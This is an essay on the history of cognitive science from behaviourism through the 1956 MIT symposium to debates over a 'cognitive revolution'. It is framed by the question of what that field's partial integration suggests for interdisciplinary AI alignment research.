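# How cognitive science came together and came apart, and what that suggests for AI alignment

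## The disciplines before 1956 and the terms of the question

Cognitive science is the joint study of the mind by psychologists, linguists, philosophers, computer scientists, neuroscientists and anthropologists. It took shape in the 1950s around the idea that thinking is a kind of computation, and by 1979 it had its own journal and society. In *The cognitive revolution*, George Miller (2003), an experimental psychologist at Harvard, dated its conception to a September 1956 symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where he spoke. His account is a memoir, and he warned that it lacked a historian's scholarship, but it remains a useful guide to the six disciplines before the symposium. He recalled that around 1950 psychologists, anthropologists and linguists were redefining their fields, while computer science and neuroscience were only coming into existence.

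### Behaviourism

Most American experimental psychologists of 1950 studied behaviour, and many were behaviourists, who held that psychology should study only observable behaviour and avoid explanations in terms of inner mental states. John Watson had launched behaviourism with *Psychology as the Behaviorist Views it* (Watson, 1913), which attacked introspection, the method by which trained observers reported on the contents of their own consciousness. Watson pointed out that when a psychologist could not reproduce a result, colleagues blamed his introspection, whereas a chemist's critics would look for impure chemicals or a poor instrument. He doubted that any psychologist could describe a sensation in terms that three others of different training would accept. He wanted a psychology of stimulus, response and habit, in which one could predict the response from the stimulus and infer the stimulus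 from the response. He had come to this view from research on animals, and he saw no dividing line between them and people.

A person can accept some parts of behaviourism and reject others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* distinguishes methodological, psychological and analytical versions. Methodological behaviourism holds that a public science should not study private mental states. Psychological behaviourism holds that the sources of behaviour lie in the environment and in a history of rewards. Analytical behaviourism, a philosophical view, holds that statements about someone's mind are about behaviour, so that to say someone believes it is raining means that the person tends to act in certain ways. B. F. Skinner, the most prominent behaviourist of the period, combined all three. In his kind of experiment, a hungry rat receives food when it presses a lever while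 a light is on, and afterwards it is more likely to press when the light is on. Such experiments are appealing because the experimenter can report the light, the press, the food and the changed frequency without mentioning what the rat expects. *Behaviourism, methodological and scientific* (Gallistel, 1998) says that radical behaviourists such as Skinner also assumed that no innate principles guide learning and that one general process serves for every kind of problem.

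By the time Miller reached Harvard as a graduate student in the early 1940s, the change was complete. He summed it up as a list of renamings: "Perception became discrimination, memory became learning, language became verbal behavior", and intelligence became whatever intelligence tests test. The new words did not mean quite the same as the old. Perception concerns how something looks to a person, while discrimination concerns whether the person responds differently to two stimuli, which an experimenter can count. Memory suggests something a person keeps between Monday and Friday, whereas learning, in the behaviourist's sense, is the difference between Monday's responses and Friday's. The new terms gave experimenters measurements that anyone could repeat, but left them without a way of asking what happened between the events they measured.

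Miller worked on speech and hearing. He sometimes found the translation tricky there, and recalled that a scientist's reputation could depend on doing it well. In the preface to his 1951 book *Language and Communication* he declared a behaviouristic bias. Rereading the book later, he judged it eclectic and thought that by Skinner's standards it had little or nothing to do with behaviour. Some of the period's behaviourism was probably a matter of vocabulary and professional caution, though the evidence here is one man's recollection half a century later.

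Many psychologists had never accepted behaviorism. Miller stressed that the mind had not disappeared from social or clinical psychology, and that only experimentalists in the United States "really believed that behaviorism would work". When he grew dissatisfied with it himself, he turned to the social psychology of his colleague Jerome Bruner. In Cambridge, England, Frederic Bartlett had kept studying memory and thinking; in Geneva, Jean Piaget was studying the minds of children; in Moscow, A. R. Luria treated brain and mind as a whole. Miller and his colleagues knew this work well and were encouraged by it.

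The history of clinical psychology is messier than Miller's remark suggests. Behaviourism later spread into the clinic, where it produced behaviour therapy. Baars recounts in *The Cognitive Revolution in Psychology* that experimentalists were meanwhile moving towards a cognitive view, though whether this amounted to a revolution is disputed. Their clinical colleagues, often in the same building, were moving the opposite way. Baars thinks this did not deter the experimentalists because experimental psychology was insulated from applied fields.

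### The neighbouring disciplines

Philosophers of mind asked what it means to say that someone believes, wants or feels something, and around 1950 several leading ones gave answers close to behaviourism. Gilbert Ryle's work contains a version of analytical behaviourism, and Carl Hempel held that every meaningful psychological statement could be translated into statements about physical behaviour. This approach was attractive because beliefs no longer required an immaterial mind. But it was hard to translate one mental term without using another. Arriving at the dentist's at two o'clock shows that a patient believes the appointment is at two only if the patient also wants to be on time, so the translation of the belief has to mention a want. Braddon-Mitchell (1998), in *Behaviourism, analytic*, considers a different objection the most telling. We ordinarily suppose that jealousy causes jealous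 behaviour, but if jealousy is just the tendency to behave that way, it cannot be the cause, because nothing causes itself.

Descriptive linguists set out the sounds and word forms of a language and the rules for combining them. They could do this without asking how speakers came to know those rules. Miller began to regard grammatical rules as hypotheses about mental processes only after he absorbed the work of the linguist Noam Chomsky in the mid-1950s.

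A few anthropologists studied how the members of a culture classify the things around them. Benjamin Lee Whorf had written about how language affects thought. Ward Goodenough and Floyd Lounsbury were developing componential analysis, which breaks the meanings of related words, such as kinship terms, into a few features like sex and generation.

The people who studied the brain were physiologists, anatomists, neurologists or psychologists, because neuroscience was not yet a discipline with its own departments. The psychologist Donald Hebb had proposed that groups of nerve cells come to work together as "cell assemblies", and researchers at IBM later tested this theory on a computer.

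The study of computers was the newest of the six. Engineers and mathematicians came to it from wartime work on control systems, signal detection and computers. Two of their theories had already attracted readers in other fields: Norbert Wiener's cybernetics, which deals with control through feedback in animals and machines, and Claude Shannon's information theory, which measures how much information a message conveys by how improbable the message is. Neither was a theory of mind. Miller had some early success applying Shannon's measure to psychology, but gave up because the probabilities explained little about the psychological processes that produced them.

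### Representation and computation

The view that would bring these people together rests on two terms. The first is representation, an internal state that stands for something and that a person or machine uses in processing. Someone who reaches for an object because they take it to be a wallet has a representation of it as a wallet, and that state is part of the explanation of why they reach. Skinner would have objected that such explanations presuppose what they are supposed to explain, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes clear that he did not deny that inner activity occurs. If we say that a man recognises his wallet because something inside him recognises it, we still have to explain the recognition.

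A computation transforms representations by rules, and each step can be simple enough for a machine to carry out. Explaining recognition as computation therefore requires no second recogniser inside the first. The computational theory of mind is the claim that thinking consists of such processes, as running a computer program does. The theory also seemed likely to resolve the philosophers' difficulty about jealousy, since a state inside the machine can cause what the machine does next.

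### One problem, studied separately and jointly

The English past tense is a small example of such a rule, and it shows what working together requires of two disciplines. Regular verbs whose stem ends in a *t* or *d* sound add a syllable, as in *melted*. Those whose stem ends in any other voiceless consonant (one made without vibrating the vocal cords, like *p* or *k*) add a *t* sound, as in *stopped*. All others add a *d* sound, as in *climbed* or *played*. This rule can be written as a computation that takes a representation of the stem, checks its last sound and produces a past-tense form. A linguist who states the rule is describing English and makes no claim about any child.

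A psychologist can study the same verbs with quite different aims. Children learning English produce forms such as *hitted* and *feeled*, and the psychologist Kuczaj set out to record how often each type of error occurs at each age. Kuczaj was also interested in a proposed universal of language learning, that children prefer to mark a meaning with an audible ending. If they do, they should at some point replace the correct *hit* and *put* with *hitted* and *putted*.

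If the linguist publishes the rule, the psychologist publishes the error counts, and neither goes further, the study of the past tense is multidisciplinary, because several disciplines study one subject, each with its own concepts and methods. *Facilitating Interdisciplinary Research* (2005), a report from the US National Academies, defines multidisciplinary work as work in which each discipline makes a separate contribution and the results are added together but not necessarily integrated. Work is interdisciplinary when the disciplines merge concepts, methods or theories into something they share.

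Jean Berko attempted this for the past tense in *The Child's Learning of English Morphology* in 1958. A child who says *melted* may have memorised the word, so Berko made up verbs that no child could have heard. She showed children a picture of a man swinging an object, told them that he knew how to *rick* and had done the same thing yesterday, and asked them to complete "Yesterday he ...". The linguist's rule determined which endings she needed to test, and the design came from experimental psychology. She put standard questions to two age groups, preschoolers of four and five and a class of 61 first-graders between five and a half and seven, and used the answers of twelve adults as the measure of correctness.

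Among both the preschoolers and the first-graders, 73 per cent produced *ricked*. For the real verb *melt*, 72 and 74 per cent gave *melted*, but only 32 and 33 per cent gave *motted* for the invented verb *mot*, which ends in the same sound and falls under the same clause of the rule. Most of the children knew *melted* but could not yet extend its ending to a new verb. They also had trouble with *spow* (36 and 59 per cent), which needs only a plain *d* sound, so the pattern is not perfectly consistent. Still, neither a grammar nor a count of errors on real verbs would have revealed the gap between *melted* and *motted*.

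Berko's stated aim was to discover "the psychological status of a certain kind of linguistic description", which is a question about the linguist's rule as much as about the child. This aim went beyond borrowing a rule from linguistics, which the National Academies treat as short of interdisciplinary research.

Joint work of this sort does not guarantee agreement. In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland presented a network of simple connected units that learned past-tense forms from examples, and two years later Steven Pinker and Alan Prince attacked it. The argument has continued over newer networks. Kirov (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, held that modern networks answer most of the original criticisms, whereas *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) reports that networks still fail to reproduce the errors that children make. The two sides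 do at least share a problem and a body of evidence, and each can say what result would count against the other.

A field can also stop at partial integration, where it shares a name, meetings and journals but most of its work stays inside one or a few disciplines. Suppose the past-tense researchers start a society and a journal, and both linguists and psychologists join. Twenty years later, nearly every article reports an experiment on children and cites other experiments on children, while grammars come up only in an occasional conference session.

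Such a field may lack either diversity or integration, which *The Value of Diversity in Cognitive Science* (Bender, 2019) distinguishes. A field is diverse if the other disciplines take part, and integrated if the participants share theories, concepts and methods. The imaginary society is short of diversity, but filling half its seats with linguists would not integrate it if the two halves never read each other's work. Diversity is also easier to count. Bender notes that when a field absorbs an idea thoroughly, later researchers forget which discipline it came from, so successful integration can leave little trace in the figures.

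### The two questions

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their designers, users or society intend. Computer scientists build and test the systems, but philosophers, psychologists, economists and political scientists have long worked on what people intend and whose intentions should count. Cognitive science was an earlier attempt to build one field out of several, and alignment researchers who hope to bring these disciplines together have half a century of evidence about how it went.

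Researchers dispute what that evidence shows, so the first thing to settle is what happened to cognitive science. Núñez, Allen and colleagues (2019), in *What happened to cognitive science?*, concluded that a multidisciplinary programme "failed to transition to a mature inter-disciplinary coherent field" and that psychology had largely subsumed it. Cooper (2019), in *Multidisciplinary flux and multiple research traditions within Cognitive Science*, answered that many early researchers never intended such a transition. They therefore disagree about the standard for judging the field as well as the result. In 2005, the National Academies had presented cognitive science as an example of a field that grew up between disciplines, and pointed to the seven disciplines that the Cognitive Science Society embraced. Such a list is evidence of the field's diversity but doesn't establish whether its disciplines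 were integrated.

If cognitive science failed to integrate fully because of conditions that alignment does not share, its history is a poor guide to what alignment researchers should expect. Both fields draw on many disciplines, but so does much other research, so this is weak evidence that the history applies. Stronger evidence would be similarity in the conditions that shaped how far cognitive science integrated: whether one discipline has far more people and money than the rest, whether researchers share a theory or only a problem, how they train their students, and who funds the work.

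## Computation as a shared account of the mind, 1943 to 1960

Anyone who claims that thinking is computation has to explain how a brain could compute. In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943), the neuropsychiatrist Warren McCulloch and the mathematician Walter Pitts offered an explanation based on drastically simplified nerve cells. In their model, a neuron either fires or stays silent. It fires when the number of connections into it that are active at once reaches a fixed threshold, but a single active inhibitory connection keeps it silent. A signal takes one unit of time to pass from one neuron to the next, and the wiring never changes.

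Suppose that neurons 1 and 2 both lead into neuron 3, which has a threshold of two. If only neuron 1 fires, neuron 3 stays silent. If both fire, neuron 3 fires one moment later. Writing N₁(t) for the statement "neuron 1 fires at time t", we get

N₃(t) = N₁(t − 1) and N₂(t − 1)

Engineers call this an AND gate. Lowering the threshold to one turns it into an OR gate, which fires if either input has fired. If the threshold is one and neuron 2's connection is inhibitory, neuron 3 fires only when neuron 1 has fired and neuron 2 has not. With these three arrangements and a neuron that delays a signal, McCulloch and Pitts could build a net for any statement about which inputs fired, and when, over a fixed number of past moments, as long as the statement is false when no input fires.

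McCulloch and Pitts tried their method on an illusion. A cold object that touches the skin for a moment can feel hot, but one held there longer feels only cold. Their net has one neuron for the sensation of cold and another for the sensation of heat. The cold neuron fires if the cold receptor has fired at two moments in a row. The heat neuron fires if the heat receptor has just fired, or if the cold receptor fired three moments ago and was silent two moments ago. A cold touch lasting one moment therefore fires the heat neuron and not the cold one, so the wiring alone produces the illusion. Taken literally, the formula also produces a flash of heat at the end of every long cold contact, which is not part of the illusion they described, so the example is better read as a demonstration of the method than as a finding about skin.

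McCulloch and Pitts nevertheless made very large claims for the method. They held that a full specification of the net would give psychology "all that could be achieved in that field". They also stated, without giving a proof, that a net equipped with a tape and the means to read it can compute exactly what a Turing machine can. A Turing machine, which Alan Turing defined in 1936, is an abstract device that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a fixed table of rules. This connected nerve cells, formal logic and the theory of computers.

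They were more careful about learning, which changes real neurons. They could replace a net that learns with a fixed one that behaves in the same way, but they denied that this explained learning. They also pointed out that many different nets can behave in the same way, so nobody can work out the net from the behaviour alone. They acknowledged that this was a problem for psychiatrists, but it also gave researchers who knew little anatomy a reason to study the computation by itself. Abraham observes in *(Physio)logical Circuits* that historians and scientists often treat the paper as fundamental to the development of cognitive science.

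Shannon's measure of information reached psychologists from engineering. Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, illustrated it with a man's height. If he is equally likely to be over or under six feet tall, finding out which takes one bit of information. Choosing among four equally likely alternatives takes two bits, choosing among eight takes three, and choosing among N takes log₂ N. More generally, a message with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits.

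The bit does not depend on physical units, so an experimenter can use it to compare how well people judge the pitch of a tone with how well they judge the saltiness of water. The experimenter treats the person as an engineer treats a telephone line, measuring what goes in, what comes out and how closely the two agree. Psychologists trained as behaviourists could easily accept this measure because it leaves out what a message means and what happens inside the person.

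### The meetings of 1956

In 1956 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Shannon and Nathaniel Rochester held a conference on artificial intelligence at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. Miller recalled that nearly everyone working in the field attended. That September a special interest group in information theory held its symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The first day covered coding theory. Miller dated the conception of cognitive science to the second day, 11 September, when the speakers included two researchers with a program for proving theorems, an IBM engineer, a linguist and several psychologists.

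That date was chosen in hindsight. Miller admitted that nobody at the time thought anything special had happened, and that 1956 was only slightly better than the years on either side. The speakers presented fairly narrow work, and none proposed a general theory of the mind. Even so, their papers are the best place to see what the disciplines had begun to share.

### A program that proves theorems

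The morning began with Allen Newell of the RAND Corporation and Herbert Simon of the Carnegie Institute of Technology. In *The logic theory machine*, Newell and Simon (1956) specified a program, later known as the Logic Theorist, that finds proofs in symbolic logic. A machine could in principle find a proof by deriving everything that follows from the axioms, but the number of lines grows so quickly that this is practical only for the easiest theorems. They instead used heuristics, rules of thumb that often shorten a search but can fail, and chose ones similar to those observed in people solving problems.

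The program starts from the theorem it has to prove and works backwards. It first checks whether replacing one expression with another turns a stored formula into the theorem. If that fails, it looks for a stored formula that would reduce the theorem to an easier one. To prove Q, for instance, it may find "P implies Q" and take P as its new goal. To prove "P implies R", it may find "P implies Q" and then try to prove "Q implies R".

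A very short proof shows the last of these moves. Let the goal be "p implies p", and let the store contain these two formulas:

- p implies (p or p)
- (p or p) implies p

Replacing letters cannot turn either formula into the goal. The upper one begins with "p implies", as the goal does, so the program adopts it as a first step. The program must then get from "p or p" to p, so its new goal is "(p or p) implies p". This matches the lower formula exactly, and the search ends. The proof goes from p to "p or p" and back to p. With a harder theorem, several formulas may suggest a first step, each leading to a different new goal, so the program can try many sequences of steps that don't lead to a proof.

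The programmer J. C. Shaw got the program running on RAND's computer. History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program* reports that the program proved 38 (73 per cent) of the first 52 theorems of *Principia Mathematica*, the treatise in which Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead tried to derive mathematics from logic. The program found a better proof than the known one for one theorem. The article also reports that the team showed the program to be as good at proving theorems as a talented mathematician, but that is hard to reconcile with its failure to prove 14 elementary theorems.

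In a companion paper, Newell and Shaw wrote that the program finds proofs "in much the same way as a human does", trying different methods and adjusting some of them with experience. The 38 proofs show that the heuristics work, but not that people use them, because a program could succeed by methods no person would think of. Establishing the resemblance would require comparing the program's steps, including its wrong turns, with those of someone working on the same theorem. Still, Newell and Simon had described a process of thought, with its goals, methods and stored knowledge, in enough detail for a computer to carry it out.

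### A test of Hebb's theory

Rochester spoke next. His group at IBM had programmed Hebb's theory of cell assemblies on an IBM 704, the largest computer then available, with a core memory of 2,048 words. Hebb had proposed that when one nerve cell repeatedly helps make another fire, the connection between them grows stronger. Cells that are often active together should then form an assembly, which can stay active for a while after the stimulus ends. Brown (2020), in *Donald O. Hebb and the Organization of Behavior*, notes that later researchers most often cite the idea that connections strengthen, although he thinks the assembly may be Hebb's most important contribution.

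Hebb had set out his theory in prose, so a reader could agree that assemblies should form without checking whether they would. In *Tests on a cell assembly theory of the action of the brain*, Rochester, Holland and colleagues (1956) simulated nets of neurons based on the ideas of Hebb and the psychologist Peter Milner. Assemblies formed in an initially unorganised net, and some grew or broke into parts. The simulation also yielded a plausible mechanism for short-term memory. But the assemblies did not yet behave as the theory required, and Rochester and colleagues proposed changing both the theory and the simulation.

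This mixed result is in some ways more instructive than the Logic Theorist's. The following year, Milner (1957) published a revision of the cell assembly. He explained that Hebb had tried to use only known or highly probable properties of neurons, found them inadequate, and added other mechanisms to make the theory work. Such gaps are hard to overlook when writing a program, because the programmer has to give every neuron and connection a definite rule.

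### Chomsky's case against finite-state grammars

Victor Yngve spoke next on the statistical analysis of gaps and its relation to syntax. Noam Chomsky then argued that statistics of word sequences could not explain syntax.

Chomsky's *Three Models for the Description of Language* treats a grammar as a device that produces all the sentences of a language and nothing else. The simplest such device is a machine with a fixed number of states. It begins in one state, produces a word each time it moves to another, and finishes a sentence when it reaches the end state. Its current state is its only record of what it has produced so far. Shannon had analysed written English with machines of this type, adding a probability to each move.

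In one artificial language, every sentence is some number of *a*'s followed by the same number of *b*'s: *ab*, *aabb*, *aaabbb* and so on without limit. A machine with three states cannot produce exactly these sentences. To produce *aaabbb*, it must be in some state before the first *a* and after each *a*. That makes four points, so with only three states it must be in the same state at two of them. If it is in the same state after the first *a* and after the third, for example, it can produce three *b*'s after the first *a*, just as it can after the third. It can therefore also produce *abbb*, which is not in the language.

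The same happens whichever two points share a state, and a bigger machine still fails on a longer string. A machine with a thousand states fails on a thousand *a*'s followed by a thousand *b*'s. Chomsky used a different, more general proof, which counted the pairs of positions in a sentence where changing one symbol requires a change in the other. The shorter proof above is standard in teaching, and notes on formal languages from Keio University contain a version of it.

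Two rules are enough to produce the whole language. One rewrites the symbol Z as *ab*, and the other rewrites it as *a*Z*b*. Starting from Z, we can write *a*Z*b*, then *aa*Z*bb*, then *aaabbb*. Each rule adds one *a* and one *b*, so the numbers always match. Z is part of the description but never appears in a finished sentence, so it corresponds to nothing anyone could hear. Behaviourists had tried to do without elements of this kind.

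Chomsky claimed that English has the same property. "If" requires a later "then", and "either" requires a later "or". Any sentence can stand between them, including one with its own "if" or "either", as in "If either the train is late or the bus is full, then we shall walk". The closing words must come in the reverse order of their opening words, and the grammar doesn't limit how many pairs can be nested this way. So no finite-state machine can produce every English sentence and nothing else.

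Chomsky considered the objection that nobody speaks in sentences nested a thousand deep, or even ten deep. If we set a maximum sentence length, a finite-state grammar becomes possible, because even a list of sentences would count as one. But he thought such a grammar would be too complicated to be of much use or interest, while the two rewriting rules stay as short as before. I think this answers the objection if the aim is to describe English, though one could still doubt the argument as an account of a speaker, whose memory soon runs out.

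Chomsky rejected the idea that better statistics would gradually approach a grammar. "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and the same words in reverse order are both nonsense, but only the first is grammatical. In 1956 it was fair to assume that no two neighbouring words in either string had ever occurred together, so a machine that only counted sequences would rate both strings as equally unlikely. English speakers do distinguish them, reading the first with the intonation of a normal sentence and the second like a list. The example is evidence against counting particular words, but it doesn't settle whether a statistical model that groups words into classes could do better.

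Rewriting rules also assign each sentence a structure. Chomsky's example was "they are flying planes", which a simple grammar can produce in two ways. Grouping "are flying" together gives the meaning that some people are piloting planes, and grouping "flying planes" together gives the meaning that some objects are planes in flight. Chomsky thought rewriting rules were too clumsy for describing other facts about English, so he added transformations, which turn one structure into another. One of them takes the structure of "the man ate the food" and produces "the food was eaten by the man". He claimed that transformations made the grammar much simpler, but he did not claim to have proved that rewriting rules alone could not describe English.

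Chomsky compared the derivation of a sentence to a proof, with the starting symbol as the axiom and the rewriting rules as the rules of inference. Newell and Simon had discussed actual proofs that morning. Both projects described a system that transforms strings of symbols by explicit rules. Elias said that other linguists had told him language was as precise as mathematics, but that Chomsky was the first to back up the claim.

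### Miller's two limits

Miller described how people get round the limits of short-term memory. He spoke after a speaker whom he lists as G. C. Szikali, whose talk was on the speed of perceptual recognition. The University at Buffalo's *7±2 Key Dates in Cognitive Science* identifies Miller's paper as a version of his "magical number seven" article, which had appeared that March. In the article, Miller described two limits and argued that they were different, though many readers remember it for the claim that the mind can hold about seven things.

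One concerns absolute judgement, in which a person identifies a single stimulus without another to compare it with. Irwin Pollack played listeners tones of different pitch and asked them to name each by a number. With two or three tones they made no mistakes, with four they made few, and with five or more they often confused them. Fourteen tones offered 3.8 bits of information, but the listeners' answers conveyed only about 2.5 bits, as much as if they had sorted the tones perfectly into six classes. Other experimenters found 2.3 bits for loudness and 1.9 for saltiness. Miller averaged the figures he had for simple qualities and got 2.6 bits, or between six and seven categories, with a range from three to fifteen categories.

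People can recognise hundreds of faces because faces differ in many ways at once. When Pollack and Lawrence Ficks varied six properties of a tone together, listeners conveyed 7.2 bits, enough to distinguish about 150 kinds of tone. They judged each property less accurately than they would have judged it alone.

The other limit is on immediate memory, the number of items a person can repeat after hearing them once. Most people manage about seven decimal digits. A decimal digit carries 3.3 bits, so seven carry 23 bits. John Hayes tested whether immediate memory, like absolute judgement, has a fixed capacity in bits. If it did, people should remember many more binary digits, which carry one bit each, and far fewer words.

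| Material | Bits per item | Span if memory held 23 bits | Approximate span observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary digits | 1 | 23 | 9 |
| Decimal digits | 3.3 | 7 | 7 |
| Words from a list of 1,000 | 10 | 2 or 3 | 5 |

Memory span shrinks as the items carry more information, but much less than it would if memory held a fixed number of bits. People can recall about nine binary digits, which carry nine bits, or about five words, which carry about 50. Miller concluded that memory holds a roughly constant number of chunks, which are familiar groupings that a person has learned to treat as single units. He conceded that he could not define a chunk exactly. Five short words contain about fifteen speech sounds, and he had only intuition to support counting them as five chunks rather than fifteen.

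Sidney Smith showed how much the choice of chunk matters. The eighteen binary digits 101000100111001110 are too many for anyone to remember individually after one hearing. Replacing each group of three with a digit from 0 to 7 turns them into 504716, which is easy to repeat. Smith taught such schemes to twenty people in a few minutes, and all the schemes helped, though less than he had expected. He then drilled himself until the translation was almost automatic, and could repeat about 40 binary digits.

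This was hard for a psychology of stimulus and response to explain, because the sounds Smith heard and the answer he had to give were the same before and after training. Training had changed how he represented the digits internally.

Miller suspected that the number seven appeared in both limits by coincidence. The Harvard Department of Psychology's *George Armitage Miller* simplifies his article by presenting the different tasks as evidence of a single bottleneck of about seven chunks. Estimates of the number have also fallen. The reading list of Virtual Labs' *George Miller Experiment* includes a 2004 paper by Gobet and Clarkson whose title proposes four chunks, or perhaps two.

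### Signal detection

John Swets and Theodore Birdsall closed the day by applying signal-detection theory to perceptual recognition. Engineers had developed the theory during the war for problems such as deciding whether a faint mark on a radar screen was an aircraft or noise. In hearing tests, it separates how well a person can tell a tone from background noise from how willing the person is to say "yes".

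One listener might report a tone on 90 of the 100 trials that contain one and on 50 of the 100 that contain only noise. A second might report it on 50 of the trials with a tone and 10 of those without. If the noise varies along a bell curve and a tone shifts the curve without changing its shape, as signal detection theory usually assumes, the two are equally sensitive, and the first is just more willing to say "yes". An experimenter who counts only correct detections will mistake this difference in caution for a difference in hearing. Here too, the psychologist had to infer an internal decision from the observed response.

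### From information to grammar

By the end of the symposium, Miller believed that psychologists' experiments, linguists' theories and programs that imitate thinking were parts of one subject, though he called this belief "more intuitive than rational". He had reached it through his work with information theory, which he soon abandoned.

Information theory had attracted Miller partly because it fitted behaviourism. In Shannon's analysis of English, each letter depends on the few letters before it, much as each response in a behaviourist's chain depends on the stimulus before it. But Miller could not extend the analysis beyond sequences of letters, and his own work on memory had meanwhile revealed a limit that could not be measured in bits. Chomsky also argued that no process of this type could produce English, however long the sequences it took into account. Grammatical rules gave Miller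 a hypothesis about the processes behind the words, which he had found missing from Shannon's probabilities.

Miller also did some of the mathematics. In 1958 he and Chomsky published *Finite state languages*, on the formal properties of the machines they both now thought inadequate for English. They showed that if two languages over the same symbols are finite-state, so is the language that combines their sentences. *On certain formal properties of grammars* (1959), in which Chomsky thanked Miller for several important observations, ranks grammars by their power, from Turing machines down to finite-state machines. In the same year Chomsky published his hostile review of Skinner's book on language.

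### The Harvard Center for Cognitive Studies

In 1960 Miller and Jerome Bruner gave this collaboration a permanent place at Harvard by turning Bruner's research group, which already called itself the Cognition Project, into the Center for Cognitive Studies. Bruner obtained a grant from the Carnegie Corporation of New York, and the dean, McGeorge Bundy, found them space. The Harvard Department of Psychology quotes Miller as saying that even in 1960 using the word "cognitive" was "an act of defiance", though less so for Bruner, who was a social psychologist.

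The Center brought young researchers together with senior scholars from several fields. Miller said the people who most influenced him there were Chomsky, the philosopher Nelson Goodman and Peter Wason, a psychologist who studied reasoning. He ran the first experiments to test Chomsky's grammar as a model of how people process sentences, and he showed in other experiments that syntax and meaning help listeners perceive speech. Like Berko's study of children's word endings, these experiments used one discipline's methods to test another's theory.

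Also in 1960, Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram published *Plans and the Structure of Behavior*. They proposed replacing the reflex, in which a stimulus sets off a response, with the feedback loop as the basic unit of behaviour. Someone hammering a nail checks whether it is flush with the wood, strikes it if it is not, and repeats this until it is. The goal is part of the mechanism, which explains how it can guide the action.

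Miller considered the Center a success, citing as evidence that its graduates became important psychologists who were not afraid of words like "mind" and "expectation". This shows success in psychology, but not how much linguists or philosophers changed their own work. Researchers elsewhere had not agreed on a name for the field either. Those at Carnegie called it information-processing psychology, and those at La Jolla in California called it cognitive science.

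### Common ground and different aims

By 1960 these researchers shared a way of explaining the mind. They tried to describe inner representations, and the rules that transform them, precisely enough for a computer to follow. The Logic Theorist works on formulas and Chomsky's grammar on strings of symbols, while Smith's trick for remembering digits is a rule for changing one code into another. McCulloch and Pitts had shown that simplified neurons could carry out rules of this sort. The statistical work of Yngve, Swets and Birdsall fit this approach less closely, even though all three spoke on the same day.

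Chomsky, Newell and Simon, and the researchers modelling neurons differed more in their aims than in their methods. Chomsky wanted to describe the grammatical knowledge of English speakers, so his grammar had to produce even a sentence with ten clauses nested inside one another, which he counted as English whether or not anyone could follow it. Newell and Simon wanted their program to simulate human behaviour, so it should break down on that sentence roughly where people do. Someone modelling neurons would not accept either result without a net of plausible cells that produced it.

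Researchers could therefore agree that the mind computes and still disagree about whether a given model was good. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, a network that learns to classify patterns, is an early example. Engineers could judge it by how well it classified them, but Rosenblatt (1962) insisted that it was "first and foremost a brain model". Those who modelled thought with symbols and those who used networks later became rival camps.

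## Whether psychology's turn to cognition was a revolution, 1955 to 1990

Psychologists often describe the years after 1955 as a revolution in which cognitive psychology overthrew behaviourism. Many took the idea from Thomas Kuhn, a historian of physics who published *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* in 1962. Whether they were right matters for cognitive science as a whole, because the joint subject Miller hoped for could succeed only if enough psychologists took up the new approach and read work from the other disciplines.

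Kuhn used the word "paradigm" for the beliefs and model experiments that the members of a mature science share. In what he called normal science, scientists solve puzzles within the paradigm and do not argue about foundations. Some puzzles, which he called anomalies, resist solution. If they seem fundamental, they cause a crisis, and the paradigm loses influence, especially on young scientists. The crisis becomes a revolution when people with a rival paradigm resolve the anomalies and take control of the journals, textbooks and grants. In a field that does not yet have a paradigm, competing schools dispute basic questions.

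If psychology followed this pattern, behaviourists should have dominated it before 1955 and then run into findings they could not explain. Younger cognitive psychologists should then have replaced them quickly.

### Chomsky's attack on Skinner

Baars calls Chomsky's 1959 review of Skinner's *Verbal Behavior* the one major public controversy of the period. In the book, Skinner extended his account of lever-pressing in rats to human speech. He argued that people say what they do because of the stimuli around them and because listeners have rewarded similar remarks in the past. A child who gets a drink after saying "water" becomes more likely to say it when thirsty.

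Chomsky argued that "stimulus", "response" and "reinforcement" have a clear meaning only where an experimenter controls the situation. In that strict sense they apply to very little of what people say, and any looser use just gives new names to what people notice, believe and want. Skinner had given the example of a person who looks at a painting and says "Dutch", which he attributed to subtle properties of the picture. Chomsky replied that the person might just as well have said that it clashed with the wallpaper, or mentioned a camping trip. Skinner could have found a property of the situation to match each remark, but only after hearing it, so he could not use the stimulus to predict the response. Chomsky also pointed out that children learn much of their language without careful rewards from their parents and soon understand sentences they have never heard. He suggested that they are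 born able to form hypotheses about grammar, though nobody yet understood how.

Skinner published no detailed reply, but Kenneth MacCorquodale, another behaviourist, published one in 1970. He read the book as a hypothesis that the principles established with animals would also account for speech, and objected that Chomsky had produced no evidence against it. He also complained that Chomsky had attributed other behaviourists' doctrines to Skinner, such as the theory that rewards work by reducing a drive. He answered the painting example by arguing that many influences act on a speaker at once, so an observer who controls none of them should not expect to predict the remark. This is a fair defence of Skinner's claim as a hypothesis, but it does not provide a test of the claim on ordinary speech, and it does little to explain how children understand new sentences.

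The exchange is weak evidence of a crisis in Kuhn's sense. Chomsky's main charge was that Skinner's terms explained nothing, not that behaviourists had tried and failed to explain a particular result. Baars adds that Chomsky was still little known in 1957 and that Skinner was a respected but untypical behaviourist. Many other behaviourists already allowed unseen internal responses between stimulus and behaviour, so criticisms of Skinner did not necessarily apply to them.

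### Revolution, evolution or myth

Baars makes the best case for a revolution, because his account doesn't depend on an open fight. He argues that between 1955 and 1965, experimental psychologists broke behaviourist prohibitions one at a time, often reluctantly and using euphemisms. They wrote of "selective attention" rather than consciousness, and of "memory" rather than mental representation. Each term had a precise experimental definition, and behaviourists rarely objected in public, perhaps because the evidence came from the type of experiment they had pioneered. By the end of this period, psychologists were free to explain behaviour by things nobody could observe, a change one of them described to Baars as a "liberation".

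Others applied Kuhn more directly. Lachman, Lachman and Butterfield presented information processing as psychology's new paradigm in a 1979 textbook. In *The Mind's New Science* (1985), Howard Gardner wrote of a framework that prevailed by "winning the allegiance of the most gifted students of the succeeding generation".

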